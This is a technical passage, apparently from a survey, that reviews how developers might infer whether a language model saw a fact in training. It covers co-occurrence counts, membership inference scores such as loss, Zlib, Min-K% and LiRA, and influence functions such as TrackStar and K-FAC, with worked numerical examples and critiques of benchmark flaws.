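Many questions are not about a pair of named entities. For these, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents per question that a keyword search rated most relevant. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 50.6%, still about twice the baseline of 25.0%. Finding all the text that supports an answer is evidently even harder when there are no names to count.

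#### Facts that arrive from another language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, deleted facts from an entire stage of training. They took a model with 572 million weights that had learned from English text and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some of the original English. Before this second stage, they removed Persian sentences about 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. They tested each fact by completing a Persian sentence with the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, and checking which version the model rated most probable. They trained a separate model on each version of the Persian text:

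| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Everything | 46.6% |
| No sentences that name both subject and object | 40.0% |
| No sentences that name the subject | 32.4% |
| A similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2% |

Training on all the Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. About two-thirds of this gain remained when Oji and colleagues removed the co-occurrences, and just under a third when they removed every sentence that named the subject. The last row shows that the loss of text in general did not cause these smaller gains.

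Some of the facts had probably survived in the Persian text itself, because a filter that looks for both names in one sentence misses a statement spread over two. The results fit this explanation. After the researchers removed co-occurrences, the model still got 30.1% of the facts it missed in English right in Persian, so it is unlikely to have carried them over from English. When the researchers removed every sentence with the subject's name, the figure dropped to 24.4%, about the same as for the model with no Persian training.

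The model did learn other facts from English. When the Persian text did not contain the subject's name, the model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian if it knew the fact in English, compared with 24.4% if it did not. The model without Persian training showed almost no gap, so the facts it knew in English were not simply easier to guess. Among facts known in English, accuracy was near its lowest level for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and reached 46% to 51% for subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. A developer who counted only Persian documents would have found zero for all these subjects.

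Oji and colleagues describe the transfer as very limited, and they studied only one small model and two languages with different scripts. Their results also show how much good guessing can raise a score. When they chose the wrong options at random, the model that had never seen the subject's name in Persian scored 42.4% instead of 32.4%. A Persian name is enough to make an Iranian city a good guess for a birthplace if the other options are in Europe.

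A zero co-occurrence count is weak evidence that the model cannot answer. If the subject's name never appears in any language or spelling, that is much stronger evidence and would justify "abstain" in most cases. But few of the questions a developer needs to label are likely to be about subjects that a large web collection never mentions.

### A famous name with an unrecorded detail

Kandpal and colleagues found that the frequency of a name stops being informative when the name hardly ever appears with the answer. Suppose a user asks what Albert Einstein ate for breakfast on his thirtieth birthday, and no document records it. Because Einstein's name appears extremely often, a rule based only on the subject's popularity would have the model answer from memory, and the model would almost certainly invent something.

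A co-occurrence count should do better, but it needs an object to search for, which the developer doesn't have here. Counting the model's own proposed answer, such as "porridge", is risky because unrelated mentions would match. The frequency of the relation is more useful. Few documents record what anyone ate on a particular morning, so a rule that uses both subject and relation could make the model search before answering. If the search found nothing, the model should abstain.

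### A frequent falsehood

A count can also be high for a false claim. Many pages mention the Great Wall of China and its supposed visibility from the Moon, some of them to deny it. Someone relying on the co-occurrence count would expect the model to be accurate about this claim, when it may only have had many chances to learn the error.

Pan and colleagues tested models on disputed facts, where authoritative sources supported both versions. They counted the documents that supported each version in a public web collection, as a substitute for the models' actual training data. When the count for the more common version was one standard deviation higher, the share of responses that gave some but not all of the documented answers was 14.2 percentage points higher, and the share that failed altogether was 10.2 points lower. When the count for the rarer version was one standard deviation higher,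 the share that gave every documented answer was 15.1 points higher. These are correlations, but they suggest that exposure to one version does little to help a model recall the other.

A high count for a name is also poor evidence that a model's information about it is current. When a prime minister leaves office, years of older documents still name them as prime minister. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models further on the latest versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia articles. The frequency of a person or place was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned the updated information. But even for frequent names, the models repeatedly learned the new facts and then lost them as training continued.

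For disputed or false claims, the developer should compare the counts of the competing answers. If 50 documents give a person's correct birthday and 500 repeat a wrong one, the model is more likely to repeat the wrong date, even though the count of 50 alone seems to support the label "answer". To calculate the correct date's share of these documents (one in eleven), the developer must already know which date is correct, and could then ask the model and check its answer.

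## Membership inference as a test of what was seen

Counting how often a fact appears requires the training data or a public collection that resembles it. Many developers who want to teach a model to abstain have neither, because they start from an open-weight model whose makers kept the data secret. Membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it was trained on a given text, might help them. Researchers developed it mainly to detect privacy leaks and unlicensed use of copyrighted text, so they call the methods *attacks*. To produce exposure labels, an attack would have to identify texts that the model was not trained on.

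### The task and the main scores

*OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) defines membership inference for a model *M* trained on an unknown collection of texts *D*. For a candidate text *x*, the attack calculates a score *s*(*x*; *M*) and predicts that *x* is in *D* if the score is at least a threshold λ. Texts in *D* are *members* and all others are *non-members*. The attacker usually needs the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, but not its weights.

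The simplest score uses the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the model gives each of the *n* tokens a probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, based on the tokens before it, then:

loss(*x*) = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is 0.83. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests membership. But the loss is also low for any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice, whether or not the model saw that copy. The other scores try to correct for this:

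| Score | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | loss(*x*) | One run of the text through the model |
| Zlib | loss(*x*) ÷ compressed length of *x* | The same run, plus compressing the text |
| Min-K% | Average of −ln *p* over the K% least likely tokens | The same run |
| Reference | loss(*x*) − a second model's loss on *x* | One run through each of two models |
| LiRA | Likelihood of the loss if *x* is a member ÷ its likelihood if not | Training many more models, often over 100 |

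For the first four, a lower value suggests membership, so the attacker reverses the sign before applying the threshold. Repetitive text has a low loss, but zlib, a common compression program, also compresses it to a short file, so dividing the loss by the compressed size partly corrects for the repetition. Min-K% assumes that an unseen text contains more tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. With K set to 25, the four-token text scores 2.30, because only its least likely token counts.

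LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, measures how much training on the text *x* changes a model's loss on it. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design as the target, some on data that include *x* and some on data that don't. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to each group's losses on *x* and compares how likely the target's loss is under the two distributions. Suppose the losses average 2.9 with the text and 3.0 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.9, the likelihood ratio is 1.65, which is only weak evidence of membership. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation because it trains only models without *x* and checks how unusual the target's loss would be among them.

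Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used only the text a model generates, without its token probabilities. They gave the model the beginning of a document, sampled several continuations and measured how much of the real continuation the samples reproduced. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.64 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages. They acknowledged that WikiMIA's members and non-members come from different periods, which is a serious flaw.

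### Why a single pass leaves little trace

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five scores on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection with a held-out part that can serve as non-members. For the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the AUC across the whole collection was 0.513 for loss, 0.515 for Zlib, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference score. Among the individual sources, only GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6.

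One cause is that developers usually train a model on most of its data only about once. Each text slightly changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, and billions of later tokens change them again. When Duan and colleagues tested saved versions from different points in training, the attacks generally improved early and then got worse as training continued.

Repetition makes membership easier to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 44 million weights each, one for a single pass over a full dataset and the other for two passes over half of it. Both processed the same number of tokens, but the membership inference AUC was 0.620 for the single-pass model and 0.744 for the two-pass model.

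The other cause is that non-members share much of their wording with members. In the Pile, about a third of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia texts also appear in the training part, as do 41% of those in held-out medical papers. When Duan and colleagues kept only the held-out medical papers with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of the Min-K% attack rose from 0.512 to 0.792. The attack was therefore responding mostly to unfamiliar wording, which a text absent from the training data may not contain.

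A favourable choice of texts can make an attack look much better than it usually is. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, ran 4,860 experiments per method across different sources, text lengths and Pythia model sizes. Most AUCs fell between 0.50 and 0.52, although a minority were clearly higher. The best threshold also varied with source and model size, so a developer could not simply reuse a published one.

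### High scores that came from dates

Earlier studies had reported much better results, including an AUC of 0.84 on WikiMIA. WikiMIA's members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. An attack can separate the two by recognising recent topics, even if it detects nothing about the training data.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested "blind" attacks, which guess whether a passage was in the training data without consulting the model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of WikiMIA's non-members, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the members. Checking whether every date in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier based only on which words appeared identified 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published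 result on all eight datasets they examined, though sometimes only narrowly.

Even a one-month gap between members and non-members can matter. One dataset used scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4".

Duan and colleagues measured how much such a gap can inflate a real attack's AUC. Against the largest Pythia model, the reference score had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia when members and non-members came from the same period. The AUC rose to 0.796 when they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards.

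An event's date helps predict whether a model lacks information about it, since the training data does not cover events after its cutoff. But a developer can use the date directly, without calculating a membership score.

### Results on matched texts

A fair test of membership inference needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model saw them. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tests a version of a model saved late in training. Because the order of the training data is known, it can use texts from before that point as members and texts from after it as non-members. Existing attacks had limited success on these sets.

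Shi and colleagues built matched sets of members and non-members from nine sources in OLMo 2's training data, covering pretraining, mid-training and post-training. They chose non-members from the same sources and discarded any in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. They then chose members with vocabulary similar to that of the non-members and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A blind classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source, so word choice alone did not reveal membership.

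Among 18 membership inference attacks tested on four sizes of OLMo 2, the best average AUC was 0.68. Zlib, one of the oldest scores, and a newer method trained on labelled examples both achieved this. The newer method's average fell to 0.61 when it was tested on a source that was not among its training examples.

The attacks work even less well on ordinary text than the AUC of 0.68 suggests. The more effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86 on three sets of purpose-made mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. On pretraining text, where models learn most of their facts, the best attack averaged 0.61 and Zlib 0.59. The test does not cover Wikipedia, one of the most relevant sources for factual questions, because Shi and colleagues found no suitable non-members for it.

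The filter may also have made the task easier, because Duan and colleagues had found that removing non-members with familiar wording raises the scores. Shi and colleagues limited this effect by matching the vocabulary, but did not match how difficult the texts were to predict.

They then repeated the test with randomly chosen members instead of matched ones. The AUC of every unsupervised attack they compared changed significantly on at least three of seven sources, by as much as 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the loss score's AUC rose by 0.29 while Zlib's fell by 0.31. This is a problem for a developer labelling questions, because the known and unknown facts in a real question set will usually differ in topic, date and style. The developer would not know whether these differences made the attack look better or worse than it was.

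### Attacks with 128 reference models

The scores that need no extra training might be too weak to detect the trace a text leaves in a model. To test how well a stronger attack could work, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on parts of a public web collection. They used 128 of these models for each LiRA attack in their main tests, and using 256 instead raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

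Under typical conditions, with one training pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model's AUC was only 0.553. The attack worked better under less typical conditions. For example, after ten passes over the same data, the AUC for a model with 140 million weights was 0.797.

The predictions for individual texts were also unstable. For many members, LiRA's chance of classifying them correctly was close to one half, so the result could change with the order of the training data. Jebreel and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on images and shopping records. At very strict thresholds, repeated runs flagged largely different examples. The flags also became much less precise when members made up 10% or less of the candidates.

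Few developers could use LiRA in practice, because it requires enough computing power to train dozens of models, along with data and a training recipe similar to the original model's. Those who could would find it easier to ask the original model the questions and label its answers.

### One document or a whole collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure more directly. They repeated the middle training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens, and replaced a small part of the original data with documents of their own. They started with 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model predicted them beforehand, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data.

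Ai2 had already released a model from the original run. Banaei and colleagues trained theirs on the same data in the same order, except for the replacements. This made the released model a near-perfect reference, better than any real attacker would have.

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts that the model had not seen before the new run. The training data for that run included one document from each pair, once. On average, the log probability of each token rose by 0.0221 more in the included document than in its partner, which makes each token about 2.2% more likely. The included document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

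The average effect was still too small to identify most individual documents. It was smaller than the standard deviation of the difference within pairs, which was 0.0309. Even with the near-perfect reference, the AUC was 0.767, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members correctly identified only 3.8% of members. Without a reference, Zlib had an AUC of 0.517 and Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527.

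Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while limiting the expected share of errors among those identified to 5%. When half of the candidates were members, their best method identified 48 of the 1,982 scientific papers in the training data. When members made up 5% of the candidates or fewer, it identified none. Short forum posts were much easier to identify. A simpler score, with a separate threshold for each source, detected 52.0% of those in the training data at a false positive rate of 1%.

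#### Why pooling works for collections

A signal too weak to detect in one document can become clear when averaged over many. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so for 13 pairs it is 0.0309 ÷ √13, or about 0.0086. The average effect of 0.0221 is about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the 5% significance level. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier saved version of the model, which a real attacker could obtain.

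*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing attacks work on large language models only when they combine evidence from several documents. This approach can help a publisher find out whether a developer used its archive, because every article provides evidence about the same question.

Abstention requires a separate label for each fact. Suppose a newspaper's archive contains 1,000 obituaries, each with a different person's birthday. Pooling membership inference results across the obituaries could show that the archive was in the training data, but it would give all 1,000 birthdays the same label, including any from obituaries that the developer had filtered out and any that the model had failed to store.

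In principle, the developer could pool several documents about one fact. They would need a dozen or more pages that state the birthday, and a similar number of matched pages that the model certainly hadn't seen. But a birthday that appears on a dozen pages is no longer very obscure, and the facts that most need testing may appear on only one page.

Repetition creates the same difficulty. At a false positive rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues could detect a paper in about 6% of cases when they put one copy into the training data, and in 79% when they put in eight. These figures are imprecise because they come from roughly 100 pairs per level of repetition, but they suggest that the test works best where the model is most likely to know the fact already.

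Pooling also cannot correct a biased comparison. Most of the inserted text consisted of scientific papers, and training on it made the model better at predicting scientific papers it had never seen. This gain was 0.0421, larger than the 0.0232 that came from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

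### What these scores would mean for labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 items, 800 of which were in a model's training data. The developer sets the threshold of a membership test so that it wrongly flags 10% of those 800 as unseen. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC determines how many of the other 200 the test correctly flags.

For an AUC of 0.60, the averages of the two groups are 0.36 standard deviations apart. The threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average for seen items, so it lies 0.92 above the average for unseen ones. About 18% of the unseen items exceed it, which is 36 of the 200. The test also flags 80 seen items, so 36 of its 116 flags are correct, or 31%. The same calculation for other values gives:

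| AUC | Unseen items flagged (of 200) | Seen items flagged (of 800) | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.60 (about the best on pretraining text) | 36 | 80 | 31% |
| 0.68 (the best average on matched texts) | 54 | 80 | 40% |
| 0.77 (with a near-perfect reference) | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Using a membership test with an AUC of 0.68, the developer would wrongly label 80 seen items "abstain" and 146 unseen items "answer". A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer seen items but miss even more unseen ones.

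Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and assuming they do can overstate how many members an attack detects. Under that assumption, an attack with an AUC of 0.767 should detect about 10% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, but Banaei and colleagues' basic score detected 3.8%.

These error rates also measure only mistakes in detecting whether the model saw an item, not whether it can answer, so the labels could be wrong even when the membership test is right.

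### A text is not a fact

If a developer tests one web page about Warsaw and correctly finds that it was not in the training data, the model can still name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, because that fact appears on thousands of other pages. A negative result would support abstaining only if it covered every text that might state the fact, in any wording or language. If the developer could list all those texts, their number would already be useful evidence about how well known the fact is.

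Membership scores are sensitive to small changes in wording. Duan and colleagues took texts from the Pile's training set and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members as members, the loss score flagged only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts, and the reference score 8.2%. Both attacks flagged the altered texts less often than texts the model had never seen, although most of the altered texts' content was in the training data.

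Banaei and colleagues found a related effect with two versions of the same scientific papers. They trained the model on text from the papers' source files, then tested it on text from the PDFs. The average effect on the PDF text was about 35% as large as on the source text, with a wide margin of error.

A developer could instead calculate the score for a short sentence that states the fact, such as one giving a person's name and birthday, but a short text contains little evidence. When Banaei and colleagues used only the first 16 tokens of each paper, the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.587, even with their near-perfect reference. A low loss on the birthday would also mean that the model assigns the date a high probability. Measuring this is closer to testing recall than membership, and the developer could test recall more directly by asking the model for the birthday.

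Even correctly identifying a text as training data may reveal little about what the model can produce. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. They calculated how likely the model was to continue each text correctly from its opening. Even for the member the model was most likely to reproduce, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The membership score did not indicate which texts the model could reproduce. Exact reproduction is much harder than answering a question, however, so the model might still have known some of the facts in these texts.

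### Testing for people instead of texts

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, come closer to what abstention requires by trying to determine whether a model's training data contained information about a particular person or organisation in any text. Their method requires only the model's written answers, not token probabilities.

For each person, the model received a name and a list of 20 related names, places, dates or other terms as clues, then had to say who the person was. It answered the question several times with changes, such as reordered clues, and the answers were compared for similarity in meaning. The idea is that a model with real information about someone will keep giving the same facts, while a model without any will give varying answers. A classifier then used these similarities to predict whether the person was in the training data.

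On OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model with known training data, the best AUC was 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations. Both are far higher than the results for matched texts, but the members and non-members in this test differed in other ways besides exposure.

The members were people with Wikipedia articles in the training data, and each member's clues were the first 20 names or terms in their article. The non-members were invented people, whose names Zhu and Yang made by joining the first half of one real name to the second half of another. Each of a non-member's 20 clues came from a different, randomly chosen page. A member's clues might therefore include a football club, its stadium and two teammates, while a non-member's might include a Roman emperor, a bank and a river.

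A model could give consistent answers about the first person without having read about them, by inferring from the clues that the person plays football. The second set of clues doesn't support a similar guess, so the answers would vary. The classifier may therefore have detected whether the clues belonged together.

One of Zhu and Yang's observations supports this explanation. When they tested Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, its responses about the invented people often described the clues as a seemingly random assortment. They interpret this as a sign of the model's sophistication, but it also shows that the clues alone could reveal which people were invented.

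Several controls could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give the invented people clues from a single article and give the real people unrelated clues. They could also train a blind classifier on the clues alone, as Das and colleagues did with texts. A better control would be to remove some real people from the training data and retrain the model, as Oji and colleagues did with facts in Persian.

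The theory behind the method also assumes away the problem that abstention is meant to solve. Zhu and Yang prove that no questioning strategy can extract information about a person absent from the training data, but they assume that the model never produces correct facts about such a person by chance and never consistently invents facts about them. They acknowledge that real models hallucinate, but argue that invented details will change from one prompt to the next. That is plausible for many hallucinations, but a model can also repeat the same wrong guess, for example if it always infers a person's nationality from their surname.

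Even a reliable version would give only one label per person, even though a model may correctly state a scientist's university but get their birthday wrong. Comparing answers to repeated questions may still help decide when a model should abstain. A developer could ask for the birthday several times and check whether the dates agree. This would test the model's behaviour on that fact without inferring what was in its training data.

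## Influence functions and the tracing of answers to documents

An influence function, unlike a membership test, scores each training document by how much the model's answer depends on it. A developer might turn these scores into exposure labels, marking a question "answer" if some document strongly supports the right answer and "abstain" if none does.

### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see how the loss on the question and its answer (the *query*) changes. This is the *leave-one-out* effect, and measuring it for every document would take as many training runs as there are documents. An influence function estimates it from the finished model, using three quantities:

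- The *gradient of the query*, **g**_q, has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the query's loss rises as that weight increases.
- The *gradient of the training document*, **g**_z, gives the same rates for the document's loss.
- The *curvature matrix*, *H* (also called the Hessian), describes how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the training data as a whole hold the weights firmly in place.

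The formula combines them:

influence = **g**_qᵀ *H*⁻¹ **g**_z

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a full derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. At the end of training, the weights minimise the average loss, so the gradients of all *n* documents add up to zero.
2. Removing one document upsets this balance by **g**_z/*n*.
3. The weights move until the gradients balance again. Higher curvature means a smaller move, so the shift is approximately *H*⁻¹**g**_z/*n*.
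4. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss.

Researchers usually drop the 1/*n* because it doesn't affect the ranking of documents. A positive score means that removing the document would raise the query's loss, so the document supports the answer.

#### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and ten training documents. Eight documents each contain a number that *a* should match, and the other two each contain a number that *b* should match. The loss for a document is half the squared difference between its number and the corresponding weight, so training sets each weight to the average of the numbers it should match. Let both averages be 1. Document A, one of the eight, contains 3, and Document B, one of the two, contains 2.

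The model answers the query with the sum *a* + *b*, and the correct answer is 3. The model predicts 2, so the query's loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5. The gradients are (−1, −1) for the query, (−2, 0) for document A and (0, −1) for document B. The curvature is 0.8 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, because eight of the ten documents constrain *a* and two constrain *b*.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the gradients, ignoring curvature | 2 | 1 |
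| Influence | 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| Estimated rise in the query's loss (influence ÷ 10) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Actual rise after removal and retraining | 0.33 | 1.50 |

Without the curvature, document A seems to matter more than document B. The full formula correctly ranks B first, because seven other documents constrain *a* but only one other constrains *b*. However, it estimates only a third of B's true effect, because it assumes a small change and removing B takes away half of the evidence for *b*. Removing a document may also be a large change when only one or two documents state a fact, so the formula may be least accurate for the rare facts that developers most need to label.

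### Assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the curvature is often zero or negative in some directions, so *H* may have no inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such remedies make the formula estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect.

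The leave-one-out effect is itself a questionable target. Retraining with the data in a different random order changes a model's answers, which can hide the effect of removing one document. The leave-one-out effect also misses the combined influence of several documents. If 50 documents state a person's birthday, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though the model learned the date from them as a group.

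The formula also assumes a single stage of training, but developers fine-tune chatbots after pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it with a separate inverse curvature matrix for each stage. This extension assumes that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their pretrained values. It traced facts to pretraining documents better than the single-stage formula did.

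### Three ways to approximate the curvature

The curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations:

- *GradSim* (gradient similarity) ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly. It is the cheapest method and makes the kind of mistake shown in the first row of the table above.
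- *TrackStar* first compresses each gradient by multiplying it by random numbers, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary across the training documents and the queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
- *K-FAC* treats each layer of the model separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error at the cost of another pass through the data.

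Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length, as TrackStar does, so that long documents with large gradients would not dominate the rankings. In the two-weight example, documents A and B then both score 0.71 without the curvature, while A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.89 with it. These scaled scores can rank documents, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

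Some direct evidence indicates that influence scores identify text that affects a model's performance. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random, 43% when they chose them by gradient similarity and 38% when they used EK-FAC. This test used fine-tuning data and removed a quarter of it, so it does not show that the scores can identify the one pretraining document a fact came from.

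### Stating a fact and changing an answer

A document can strongly affect a model's answer even if it never states the relevant fact, and some documents that do state it may have no effect. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar and measured both whether a passage states a fact and how much it affects the answer. They applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data, the English part of C4. Earlier studies had used smaller models or only a small sample of the pretraining data.

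For 5,415 facts, the researchers ranked the passages by their influence on the right answer. Another language model judged whether each highly ranked passage stated the fact. Each fact's score was the reciprocal of the rank of the first passage that stated it, so a fact first stated in the fourth passage scored 0.25. To measure a passage's effect on the model, the researchers trained the model on that passage alone for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages.

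They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, and with Gecko, which compares passages by meaning:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the right answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar without its curvature matrix | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
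| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

TrackStar did much better than earlier gradient methods. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.365, compared with 0.001 for an older method, TRAK. But keyword search, which needs no access to the model, was far better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact.

The last column favours gradient methods by design. A training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient, so the test measures something close to what TrackStar calculates. The test shows which passages would change the finished model now, and these may differ from the passages that originally taught it the fact. Once a model has fully learned a fact, training on it again changes the model little. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting passages for the most frequent facts.

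Some of the influential passages seem to support a guess at the answer. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top-ranked passage was a biography of a different man, a professor named Alemayehu who writes about Ethiopia, and the second was a comment on a song whose listing included both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". The model may have inferred the city from the name. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This passage supports the pattern of the answer but doesn't mention Disneyland or Walt Disney.

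Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models got larger and trained for longer. Current models are much larger, so the gap between influence and factual support may be smaller in them.

### Retraining without the fact's text

Chang and colleagues could not check whether their model had learned a fact from the passages that stated it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training models with and without those passages. They trained one 356-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

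The facts came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations between two entities. For each fact, a model ranked a list of about 32 candidate answers on average, and the fact counted as learned only if the right answer ranked first in all three wordings of the statement. The researchers considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. The models had learned only 20.5% of these facts from Wikipedia and 18.8% from Common Corpus. An exposure label with a threshold of ten co-occurrences would therefore have marked roughly four unlearned facts as "answer" for every learned one, although a larger model would probably have learned more of these facts.

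For every fact that a model had learned, they removed all sentences naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. This took out 1.2% of the Wikipedia sentences and 0.6% of those in Common Corpus. They then trained new models from scratch:

| | Wikipedia | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with at least ten co-occurrences | 3,221 | 601 |
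| Learned by both models | 398 | 61 |
| Learned only with the text | 261 | 52 |
| Learned only without the text | 158 | 30 |
| Learned by neither | 2,404 | 458 |

Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points on Wikipedia and 3.7 on Common Corpus, but these are net declines, and the losses and gains behind them were larger. On Wikipedia, the new model lost 261 (40%) of the 659 facts that the original had learned and gained 158 others.

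Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced competition between answers. With most mentions of Warsaw gone, for example, the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic might change from Warsaw to Prague. Chance could also explain the gains, since the two models were trained on text in different orders. The researchers did not train a second model on the full text for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 261 losses would have happened anyway.

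The 398 facts that survived are hard to explain if a model learns facts only from sentences that name both entities. The filter probably missed some supporting text that used other names for the entities, as in other text-removal experiments. The model may also have guessed some answers from the remaining mentions of very common entities.

#### What the top ten contained

The researchers then tested whether influence scores could identify the removed text. They used only facts that the original model had learned and the retrained one had not, since these were the most likely to depend on the removed text. For each fact, they measured the influence of training sentences on a sentence stating the right answer and on one stating a wrong answer, then ranked the training sentences by the difference.

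At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC was close. The same methods were better at tracing some grammatical patterns. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the same pattern.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Many of the rest contained only the relation, such as "capital of", sometimes with a different answer. About 22% of the top ten were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

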